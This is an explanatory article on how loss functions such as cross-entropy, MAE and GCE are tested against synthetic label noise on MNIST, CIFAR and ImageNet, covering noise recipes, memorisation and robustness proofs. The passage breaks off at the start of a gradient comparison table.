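# Testing Loss Functions with Synthetic Label Noise on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

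## What is being tested when a network is trained on wrong labels?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph of a wolf labeled "dog" or a handwritten 7 labeled "1". Large datasets nearly always contain some, because paid labelers make mistakes and search engines return pictures that don't match the query. One proposed remedy is to change the training loss, the formula that scores a model's errors as it learns, so that wrong labels do less harm. Researchers test a loss by deliberately corrupting the labels in a good dataset, training a network on it, and checking how well the network classifies new images whose labels are correct.

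### Classifiers and cross-entropy

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Inside it, a neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With $C$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, class $y$ gets the probability

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

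and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The loss compares those probabilities with the label. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the label: $L = -\ln p_y$. Suppose there are three classes, and for a picture of a cat the network computes logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the label is "cat", the loss is 0.41. If the picture is mislabelled "ship", the loss is 2.41, and it would grow without limit as the probability of "ship" approached zero.

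Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Under cross-entropy, the pull on each logit is the gap between the predicted probability and the target, which is one for the labelled class and zero for the others. So the "cat" label pulls the cat logit up with a strength of 0.33, while the "ship" label pulls the ship logit up with a strength of 0.91. Labels the network considers less probable therefore pull harder, which is useful when the labels are right.

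### The datasets

MNIST is the easiest of the three datasets. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, provide 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, train a plain network with two hidden layers on clean labels, and it classifies about 98.6% of the test digits correctly.

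CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes, in colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made it together with CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among 100 classes, so a network sees 500 training examples of each class instead of 5,000. Many of these classes are also similar to each other. They fall into 20 groups of five, one of which is maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports 93.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network and 77.25% on CIFAR-100 with the 34-layer ResNet-34, both trained on clean labels with cross-entropy.

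ImageNet is far larger, with over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, but papers on label noise usually mean the subset used in an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The competition counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable ones, which is much easier than getting the single most probable class right. By the competition's measure, the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) put human error at 5.1%.

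WebVision, which appears in many of the same papers, has natural label noise because its 2,439,574 training images came from searching Flickr and Google for the same 1,000 concepts as ImageNet's (*WebVision Database*, 2017).

### The test, step by step

The procedure itself is short.

1. Take a dataset with trusted labels and treat those labels as the truth. (MNIST has a few errors of its own, too few to matter here.)
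2. Give a known share of the training images a wrong label. This share is the noise rate, η. Under the simplest recipe, symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.
3. Train one network per loss on the corrupted labels, with the same architecture each time.
4. Score every network on the test images, whose labels nobody has touched.
5. Repeat at several noise rates, and preferably with several random starting points.

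At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10, for instance, 20,000 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong, while all 10,000 test labels are correct. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared ten losses this way, with three runs each on clean labels and at symmetric noise rates of 40, 60 and 80%.

Training pushes the network to reproduce the labels it is given, including the wrong ones, but the test compares its predictions with the true classes. A network that reproduced its training labels perfectly, errors included, would fully meet the training objective and could still do badly on the test. The test score therefore measures how well a network trained with a given loss learns the true classes despite the wrong labels.

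Researchers usually corrupt the labels of a clean training set and keep the test set clean, mainly because nobody knows the correct labels in data that is noisy to begin with. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives this reason for the practice. Researchers can also choose how much noise to inject (that paper goes from 5 to 75% in steps of ten points), so they can see where a loss begins to fail. And since they know which images have wrong labels, they can count how many of those the network has memorized. However, the errors are artificial, and each group of researchers tends to make its own kind, which *Label Noise Types* blames for unfair comparisons between methods.

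### Networks can learn labels that mean nothing

The worry is memorisation, in which a network fits the wrong labels of individual training images and its accuracy on new images drops. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that large image classifiers can memorise labels on a large scale, which had not been obvious. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without retuning anything. Each image kept its random label throughout training, but the labels had no relation to what the images showed, so the networks could fit them only by memorising them.

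On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Trained on the true labels, also without any of the usual measures against overfitting, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy but scored 85.75% on the test set. A much simpler network with three hidden layers also fit the random labels perfectly and scored 10.48% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

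ImageNet was the harder test, with 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes. The larger Inception v3 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the held-out images correctly, where chance is 0.1%. Using both dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques against overfitting, only reduced the share of random labels it fitted to 91.18%.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, which is closer to how loss functions are tested. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The share of wrong labels is slightly lower than the share of random ones, because a label drawn at random from all ten classes is correct a tenth of the time. Completely random labels on CIFAR-10 therefore amount to a noise rate of 90%.

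The result challenged an explanation in learning theory, that networks generalise well because they can express only simple rules. If that were so, random labels should have led to high training error, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that they did not. The result also means that people training on doubtful labels cannot rely on the size of the network or a good training curve to protect them from label errors.

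### Accuracy rises, then falls

However, a network usually learns something useful before it memorises the wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the whole training set, then fell as they fitted the rest. Tiny changes to held-out images could also flip the networks' answers much more often once the networks began fitting the noise, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more convoluted to fit the random labels.

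Baygorrea and Gomes measured this course in recent experiments on MNIST. They trained their two-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) under symmetric noise, ten times at each noise rate. The table gives average test accuracy at the best and last epochs. It also gives the epoch by which the network had memorised half of the wrong labels, meaning that it answered with the wrong label for half of the mislabelled training images.

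| Noise rate | Best accuracy | Last accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Half of wrong labels memorised by epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 109 | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 6 | 18 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 5 | 20 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 4 | 21 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 3 | 23 |

With four labels in five wrong, the network at its best, after about three epochs, still classified 86.3% of new digits correctly. Symmetric noise helps explain this, because it scatters the wrong labels over the nine other classes, so among the images of a 7 the label "7" still occurs about twice as often as any other. At the fifth epoch the network gave the true digit for 82.8% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200 it had memorised 96% of their wrong labels, and its accuracy on new digits had fallen to 20%. At the higher noise rates, the final accuracies are close to the share of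 correct labels in the training set, which is roughly what one would expect if the network gave each new digit the label of some similar training image.

The gradient of cross-entropy explains much of the shift from learning the correct labels to memorizing the wrong ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports the same two phases in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. At the start, the network's predictions are uncertain, so correct and wrong labels produce gradients of about the same size, and the correct labels have more effect because they agree with one another. Once the network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.99 for "cat", a correct label produces a gradient of only 0.01, while a wrong label on a similar picture produces one close to the maximum of 1. The wrong labels then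 dominate the updates, and the network begins to fit them one by one. Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier separating two clouds of points can go through both phases.

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse early in training when every update uses the whole training set instead of the usual small batches. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this reversal for arithmetic tasks and for a three-layer network on MNIST. The decline in accuracy also occurs with losses other than cross-entropy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) shows accuracy levelling off or falling late in training under some losses designed to resist noise, including generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a widely used compromise between cross-entropy and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

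### Fitting too much and fitting too little

That more forgiving loss is mean absolute error (MAE), which is proportional to one minus the probability given to the label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, which restricts how much any one wrong label can add to the loss. This seems to help on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, 40% symmetric noise reduced accuracy from 93.45% to 69.69% with cross-entropy, but only from 88.80% to 84.33% with MAE. The larger drop with cross-entropy is what one would expect if the network had memorised many of the wrong labels.

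A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels reached 16.74% accuracy with MAE, against 77.25% with cross-entropy. The MAE network underfit, failing to learn even from correct examples. A loss can cause underfitting for much the same reason that it withstands noise. When the network's prediction disagrees with an image's label, that image has little influence on training, whether the label or the prediction is wrong.

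A low test score can therefore come from either memorising wrong labels or underfitting. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy scored 14.74% and MAE 2.42%, but you couldn't tell from these scores alone that MAE's trouble had little to do with the wrong labels. The run on clean labels shows this. Accuracy on the training set would show it too, because a network that memorises does well on both correct and wrong labels, while one that underfits does badly on both.

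## How are wrong labels put into the training data?

Before training starts, a short program changes some of the labels in the training set. It uses a transition matrix with one row for each true class and one column for each label. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ ends up with label $j$, so each row adds up to one and the diagonal holds the probabilities that a label stays correct. For a picture of a frog, the program draws a label using the probabilities in the frog row, and the picture keeps that label throughout training. If the program drew a new label at every epoch, the same frog would appear under many labels, and the network would have no single wrong one to memorise. A few experiments instead add mislabelled examples to a clean dataset, but most replace existing labels.

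### Symmetric noise, in two versions

For symmetric noise with noise rate $\eta$ and $C$ classes, the matrix is

$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-\eta & \text{if } i=j \\ \dfrac{\eta}{C-1} & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

At 40% on CIFAR-10, a frog keeps its label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the nine others with probability 0.044.

Researchers use "40% symmetric noise" to describe two different procedures. In one, the program picks 40% of the images and draws each a new label from the *other* classes, so all of these labels are wrong. In the other, it draws from *all* the classes, so some images get their correct label back. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) defines both procedures. *NLNL* (2019) uses both in its experiments, under the names *symm-exc* and *symm-inc*, because some of the earlier results it compares against used one procedure and some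 used the other.

Suppose the program redraws a label from all $C$ classes with probability $p$. One redraw in $C$ returns the correct label, so the share of labels that are actually wrong is

$$\eta = p\,\frac{C-1}{C}$$

The true label then has probability $1-p+p/C$, and each of the others has $p/C$. For a nominal 80%, the two procedures compare as follows.

| Classes | New label comes from | Labels actually wrong | Probability of the true label | Probability of each other label |
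|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all classes | 72% | 28% | 8% |
| 10 | other classes only | 80% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 100 | all classes | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.80% |
| 100 | other classes only | 80% | 20% | 0.81% |

With ten classes, the true label is 3.5 times as common as any other label under the first procedure but only 2.25 times as common under the second, so the first is an easier test of a loss function at the same nominal noise rate. The difference hardly matters with a hundred classes.

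Papers differ on whether the randomly chosen label can be the true class. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) and *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) exclude the true class, while *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) includes it. In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) give each example a random label with probability $p$. They presumably draw from all classes, in which case their 60% column means that 54% of labels are wrong on CIFAR-10 and 59.4% on CIFAR-100. *NLNL* does provide this conversion, noting that its rates of 10, 30 and 50% on CIFAR-10 correspond to 9, 27 and 45% wrong labels.

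The difference is largest at 90% noise. *DivideMix* (2020) introduced a method that trains two networks to filter each other's data. It reports a best accuracy of 76.0% for this method on CIFAR-10 with "90%" symmetric noise, and 42.7% for plain cross-entropy. Its code drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, including the true one, so only 81% of the labels were wrong. The true class kept 19% of the labels, and each of the other classes got 9%. If the code had excluded the true class, the labels would have been completely random, like those of Zhang and colleagues, and no method could have learned anything from them.

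### Pair flips and similar classes

People don't mistake frogs for trucks as often as they mistake cats for dogs. Asymmetric noise imitates this by sending each class to particular other classes. Pair flips are the simplest version: every class loses a share $\eta$ of its labels to one neighbour. With three classes, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta & \eta & 0 \\ 0 & 1-\eta & \eta \\ \eta & 0 & 1-\eta \end{pmatrix}$$

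*Co-teaching* (2018) uses pair flips at a 45% rate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to simulate labellers who confuse only very similar classes.

The hand-made maps in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) are more common. Patrini and colleagues applied them to the same three datasets, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues still used this noise in 2026.

| Dataset | Flips | Classes that lose labels | Labels actually wrong at "40%" |
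|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2→7, 3→8, 7→1, 5↔6 | 5 of 10 | about 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | truck→automobile, bird→airplane, deer→horse, cat↔dog | 5 of 10 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | each class→the next in its group of five, the last→the first | 100 of 100 | 40% |

The percentage in these experiments is the chance that a label in an affected class is flipped. Only half the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are affected, so the noise rate over the whole dataset is half the stated percentage. At "40% asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10, 2,000 of the 5,000 truck images are relabeled as automobiles, and 10,000 training labels are wrong in total, half as many as at 40% symmetric noise. The symmetric and asymmetric columns therefore differ in the amount of noise as well as the kind.

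The effect also varies by label. Every image still labeled "truck" is a truck, but the label "automobile" now covers 5,000 automobiles and 2,000 trucks. Some cats are labeled as dogs and vice versa, so each of those two labels covers 3,000 correctly labeled images and 2,000 mislabeled ones. The program applies the map to the true class only once, so on MNIST a 2 can be relabeled as a 7 but not then as a 1.

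On CIFAR-100, the aquatic mammals form one group, in which beavers are relabeled as dolphins, dolphins as otters, otters as seals, seals as whales, and whales as beavers. All 100 classes lose labels this way, so the nominal noise rate is the true one. Other papers use the same name for different recipes. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* flips labels between two randomly chosen classes in each group of five, which would leave the other three unchanged and reduce a nominal 40% to a true noise rate of 16%. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) moves each class to "the next class" and doesn't mention groups. If that means the next class in the dataset's alphabetical order, apples are relabeled as aquarium fish, and the errors have little to do with similarity between classes.

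A researcher can also base the label flips on a network's mistakes. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* describes training a classifier on clean labels, counting how often it mistakes each class for another on the test set, and using those frequencies as the transition matrix.

### When the true label stops being the likeliest

A network trained only on the given labels can at best learn the most common label for each kind of image. If that label is wrong, fitting the labels more closely makes the network's predictions less accurate.

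Under symmetric noise, the true label is the most likely one as long as

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{C-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $C-1$ gives $C-1-(C-1)\eta > \eta$, and therefore

$$\eta < \frac{C-1}{C}$$

When wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the true label remains the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches 90% with ten classes, 99% with a hundred and 99.9% with ImageNet's thousand. A program that redraws each label with probability $p$, choosing uniformly from all classes, can't exceed these limits. The true label's probability exceeds each wrong label's by $1-p$, which reaches zero only when the program redraws every label.

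For pair flips the condition is $1-\eta > \eta$, so the limit is one half however many classes there are. For the hand-made maps, the same limit applies to the flip rate within an affected class, not to the noise rate over the dataset. The true label has a much smaller lead under 45% pair flips than under 50% symmetric noise. *Co-teaching* gives an example with five classes, where the lead is 10 percentage points for the pair flips (55 against 45) and 37.5 for the symmetric noise (50 against 12.5).

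Ou and Zhang (2023) state in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* that the standard robustness guarantee for symmetric losses holds under symmetric noise up to a noise rate of $(C-1)/C$. They also give a condition for a wider family of losses under less regular noise, which requires each wrong label to be less probable than the true one.

Most experiments stay within these limits. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* tests symmetric noise up to 80% but asymmetric noise only up to 40%. *DivideMix* also stops at 40% for asymmetric noise, because it says some classes become "theoretically indistinguishable" above 50%. Strictly, cats and dogs are indistinguishable only at exactly 50%, when both kinds of image carry both labels equally often. Above 50%, the two classes can be distinguished again, but most cats are labelled as dogs and most dogs as cats.

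### Two experiments past the limit

Staats and colleagues went further, to 60% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet. In each affected class, 40% of the images then keep their true label and 60% get the same wrong one. A network that learned the most common label for each class would get the five unaffected classes right and the other five wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%. Cross-entropy averaged 64.86%, MAE 65.35% and GCE 64.51%, and the best of the nine losses reached 68.40%.

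None of that supports a ranking, because eight of the nine averages have an error of between 5.6 and 6.8 points over five runs, which means the results varied widely between runs. For cross-entropy, four runs near 58% and one near 92% would produce both the published average and the published error, and the same network scored 92% with no added noise. Staats and colleagues give no results for single runs, so this is a guess from the averages. If it is right, at least one run probably did not have the intended noise, since nothing in these labels would show a network trained only on them that most images of trucks are mislabeled.

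Their results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, also look doubtful. With cross-entropy at a noise rate of 60%, accuracy was 78.07% under asymmetric noise and 78.15% under symmetric noise, and at lower rates the two accuracies also differ by no more than half a point. Asymmetric noise at 60% flips most of the labels in half the classes, which should lower accuracy much further. Both sets of runs may have used symmetric noise.

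Patrini and colleagues provide a cleaner example, also with labels flipped at a rate of 60%. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with a "forward" correction, which multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by the transition matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels. They ran the correction once with the true matrix and once with a matrix estimated from the noisy data.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, no added noise | Cross-entropy, 60% flips | Correction with the true matrix, 60% flips | Correction with an estimated matrix, 60% flips |
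|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 14-layer ResNet | 87.8% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 44-layer ResNet | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The MNIST figures are averages of five runs, and the others are from single runs. Cross-entropy came close to the expected 50% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did much worse on CIFAR-100, where the most common label is wrong for every class. Using the true matrix restored nearly all the accuracy. So the noisy labels still held enough information to separate the classes, but the network lacked the correct matching of labels to classes, which a loss function that treats all classes alike cannot supply.

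The estimated matrix helped on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, possibly because the two datasets use different maps. To estimate a row, Patrini and colleagues looked for images that a first network very confidently assigned to a label, and took the flip probabilities from the network's output on those images. On CIFAR-10, only real trucks carry the label "truck", so the search finds trucks even at 60% noise. On CIFAR-100 at that noise level, most images labelled "dolphin" are beavers, so the search probably finds beavers instead. Patrini and colleagues suspected a different cause, the small number of images per class.

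### Noise that depends on the image

These methods all use the same label probabilities for every image in a class. Under instance-dependent noise, the probabilities also depend on the image, so a truck that looks like a car is more likely to be mislabeled than one that doesn't. Each image has its own row of probabilities, and no single matrix describes the procedure. We can still count how often each class received each label, but the counts don't show which images were mislabeled.

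*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* gives a generator that works on any clean dataset.

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the clean labels.
2. Divide the teacher's logits by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax, so that class $i$ gets the probability $q_i = e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities and brings out an image's fainter resemblances to other classes.
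3. Train a second network of the same size, the student, on a weighted mixture of the true labels and the teacher's flattened probabilities.
4. Find the images that the student considers similar to another class, and change their labels to that class.

The method uses a student network because an ordinary network clusters the images of each class so tightly that similarities are hard to measure. On MNIST, the student was less accurate than a normally trained network (95% against 99%), but the variance of its internal features within a class was about seven times as large.

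Most of the resulting errors lie near the boundaries between classes, where they do more harm than scattered errors. At a 35% noise rate on Fashion-MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 89% test accuracy under symmetric noise and 76% under instance-dependent noise. Going from a tenth of the training set to all of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under symmetric noise, but accuracy under instance-dependent noise went from 77% to 76%. Symmetric noise spreads wrong labels across the classes, so with enough images the correct label is the most common one among similar images. Under instance-dependent noise, similar images tend to get the same wrong label. If most trucks that look like cars are labeled "car", adding more images doesn't make "truck" the most common label among them, even though 65% of all the labels are correct.

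Instance-dependent noise can be generated in several ways, though, and some are milder. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* uses a different generator, which takes in both the image and its true class. At a 60% noise rate on CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network trained with cross-entropy reached 37.24% accuracy with this noise, almost the same as the 38.80% it reached with symmetric noise. The gap was larger with GCE, at 52.74% against 68.23%.

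### Details that papers often leave out

Some programs corrupt an exact number of labels, and others corrupt each label independently with a fixed probability. Descriptions such as "a given proportion of training samples" fit the first method, and *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* clearly specifies the second. The difference is trivial for a whole dataset. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the second method produces an average of 20,000 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of about 110. The choice can matter for single classes when the noise rate is close to half. With 45% pair flips on CIFAR-100, a class of 500 images gets 225 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so about one of the 100 classes will by chance have at least half its labels wrong.

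The random seed matters more, because it determines which labels are wrong. If every loss trains on the same corrupted labels, differences between losses cannot come from differences in the labels, but the result holds for one particular set of errors. Drawing new errors for each run shows how much the results depend on them. Patrini and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments five times to allow for variation in both the noise and the starting weights. Staats and colleagues mention five seeds for the starting weights but do not say whether the labels changed as well. Researchers can also publish the corrupted labels so that everyone can train on the same errors. *Label Noise Types* provides such labels for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

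Researchers use a validation set of held-out images to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Patrini and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for this and left its labels noisy. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also tunes on noisy labels, because in practice a clean validation set would require somebody to check labels by hand. *DivideMix* mentions only "a small validation set" for choosing one of its settings. Keeping the validation labels clean gives the method correct information that a user with a noisy dataset would not have.

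Accuracy on noisy validation labels can also be misleading, particularly when the labelling errors depend on the content of the images. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments with 65% instance-dependent noise, the network's predictions matched 74% of the noisy validation labels but only 48% of the clean test labels. With 65% symmetric noise, they matched 30% of the noisy validation labels and 85% of the clean test labels.

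### The errors that were already there

The original labels also contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paid online workers to check them. They estimated that 0.15% of the test labels are wrong in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.85% in CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they estimated that 5.83% of the labels are wrong in the validation set, which most papers use as a test set. These are lower bounds because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

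The audit covered test data, but the training labels came from the same kind of process and probably have similar error rates. These errors are negligible for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the "0%" column for CIFAR-100 has a noise rate of perhaps 6%. Adding 40% symmetric noise would bring the true rate to about 44%, because the program flips 40% of the correct labels and leaves most of the existing errors in place. Errors in the test labels also affect the scores, so a classifier that recognised every CIFAR-100 image correctly would score only about 94%.

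Staats and colleagues suggest that these leftover errors already give losses with an upper limit an advantage. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, a modified MAE that adds a constant to the labelled class's logit scored 76.49%, while cross-entropy scored 75.88%. But the modified MAE scored 74.81% with a smaller constant, and GCE, which also has an upper limit, scored 73.90%, both below cross-entropy.

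## Why would one loss function withstand wrong labels better than another?

There are two main explanations. The better known is a proof that, for certain losses, random label errors don't change which classifier has the lowest average loss. But the proof doesn't account for memorisation. The other explanation, which covers more of what happens in practice, is that losses differ in how much a single wrong label changes the network's weights during training.

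### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, compared a classifier's average loss on correct labels with its average loss on corrupted ones. Take an image whose true class is $y$, and let $L(i)$ be the loss if its label were $i$. Weighting these losses by the label probabilities under symmetric noise gives an expected loss of

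$$(1-\eta)\,L(y) + \frac{\eta}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq y} L(i)$$

The sum over the wrong labels equals the sum over all labels, $S = \sum_i L(i)$, minus $L(y)$. Substituting that gives

$$\lambda\,L(y) + \frac{\eta}{C-1}\,S, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{\eta C}{C-1}$$

The left-hand term is the loss on the true label, shrunk by a factor $\lambda$ that is the same for every image. The right-hand term ignores the true label altogether. If $S$ has the same value for every prediction the network could make, noise only rescales the average loss and adds a constant, so the classifier with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. The factor $\lambda$ has to be positive, which again gives the limit $\eta < (C-1)/C$. A loss with a constant $S$ is a symmetric loss. (The name has nothing to do with symmetric noise.)

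MAE meets the condition. With $L(i) = 1-p_i$, the sum is $C-1$ whatever the network predicts, because the probabilities add up to one. The sum for cross-entropy is $-\sum_i \ln p_i$, which depends on the prediction. With ten classes, it is 23.0 if the network gives every class the same probability, and 61.2 if it gives one class 0.99 and splits the rest evenly. The sum grows without limit as the network becomes more certain. With cross-entropy, symmetric noise therefore adds a penalty for confidence that is absent with clean labels.

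The proof assumes nothing about the images and holds even for a simple model that cannot separate the classes. But it applies to averages over unlimited data, and when data are limited, the shrinking by $\lambda$ matters. With ten classes, $\lambda$ is 0.56 at 40% noise and 0.11 at 80%, so at 80% the difference in average loss between a good classifier and a bad one is a ninth of its value with clean labels. Ghosh and colleagues also give a bound for finite training sets, in which the allowance for sampling error is divided by $\lambda$, making it nine times as large at 80% noise. That bound is useful only if the model's capacity is small compared with the number of examples, so it provides no guarantee for networks like those of Zhang and colleagues, which can fit random labels.

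Their own experiments show a gap between the theorem and practice. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained with MAE averaged 78.1% accuracy over six runs without added noise and 53.3% at 60% symmetric noise. Cross-entropy also started at 78.1% but fell to 30.8%. MAE did much better, but it would have lost no accuracy if the theorem fully described practice. On MNIST, MAE fell only from 99.2% to 98.0%, while cross-entropy fell from 99.4% to 58.9%.

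### What asymmetric noise requires

Under asymmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues need further assumptions. Every wrong label must be less probable than the true one, and no single loss may exceed $S/(C-1)$, a bound that MAE satisfies. The hardest of these assumptions to satisfy is that the best classifier has a loss of exactly zero on clean labels.

Asymmetric noise doesn't shrink every image's loss equally. Suppose 40% of trucks are labeled "automobile" while frogs keep their labels. Moving probability from "automobile" to "truck" on a truck image then lowers the expected MAE by $0.6-0.4=0.2$ per unit of probability, but moving it to "frog" on a frog image lowers it by 1. A model that can't classify every image correctly will therefore favor frogs over trucks, which it has no reason to do with clean labels. This tradeoff disappears if the model can classify every image correctly.

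Ghosh and colleagues prove a weaker result for noise that varies in rate from image to image but still spreads the wrong labels evenly. If the lowest achievable clean loss is $\rho$, training on the noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most $\rho/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is calculated from the highest noise rate of any image. With ten classes and a highest rate of 80%, this bound is $9\rho$.

### Cross-entropy also finds the true class, given unlimited data

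It is tempting to conclude that cross-entropy, which fails the symmetry condition, must learn the wrong classes. That doesn't follow. Let $w_i$ be the probability that an image carries label $i$ after corruption. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_i w_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i + \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $p_i = w_i$ for every class. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a network trained with cross-entropy therefore learns the noisy label probabilities. For ten classes at 80% symmetric noise, these are 0.20 for the true class and 0.089 for each of the others, so the network still ranks the true class first.

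The expected MAE is $1-\sum_i w_i p_i$, which is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the likeliest label. In the same example, that gives an expected loss of 0.80, while complete confidence in a wrong class gives 0.91. The two losses therefore lead to very different probabilities but the same predicted class. Ghosh and colleagues state in an aside that MAE is also minimised at $p_i = w_i$, but that is true of the distance between the two sets of probabilities, not of the expected loss.

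Ghosh and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels leads to the same error rate on clean data as training on clean labels. Cross-entropy meets that definition here. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* distinguishes this requirement from a stronger one, common in later papers, that the best classifier itself stay the same. The symmetry condition does help a model with limited capacity, which may be unable to match the noisy probabilities and may therefore give the wrong answer for some images, but the networks in these tests have ample capacity.

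So cross-entropy fails in practice because the training sample is finite. The proof averages over all the labels an image might have received, but in training each image has only one. A network that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, minimises both cross-entropy and MAE on such a dataset. The symmetry condition therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, and if a network trained with MAE doesn't memorise the labels, it must be because training never reaches that minimum.

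### How hard each loss pulls on an unlikely label

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, explained the difference through gradients, and used the explanation to design a compromise:

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At $q=1$ this is MAE, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes cross-entropy. To see how hard each loss pulls up the logit of the labelled class, multiply how fast the loss falls as $p_y$ rises by how fast $p_y$ rises with its logit. The first quantity is $1/p_y$ for cross-entropy, $1$ for MAE and $p_y^{\,q-1}$ for GCE. The second comes from the softmax and is always $p_y(1-p_y)$. The pulls are therefore

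$$\text{CE: } 1-p_y \qquad \text{MAE: } p_y(1-p_y) \qquad \text{GCE: } p_y^{\,q}(1-p_y)$$

| Probability the network gives the label | CE | GCE, $q=0.7$ | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
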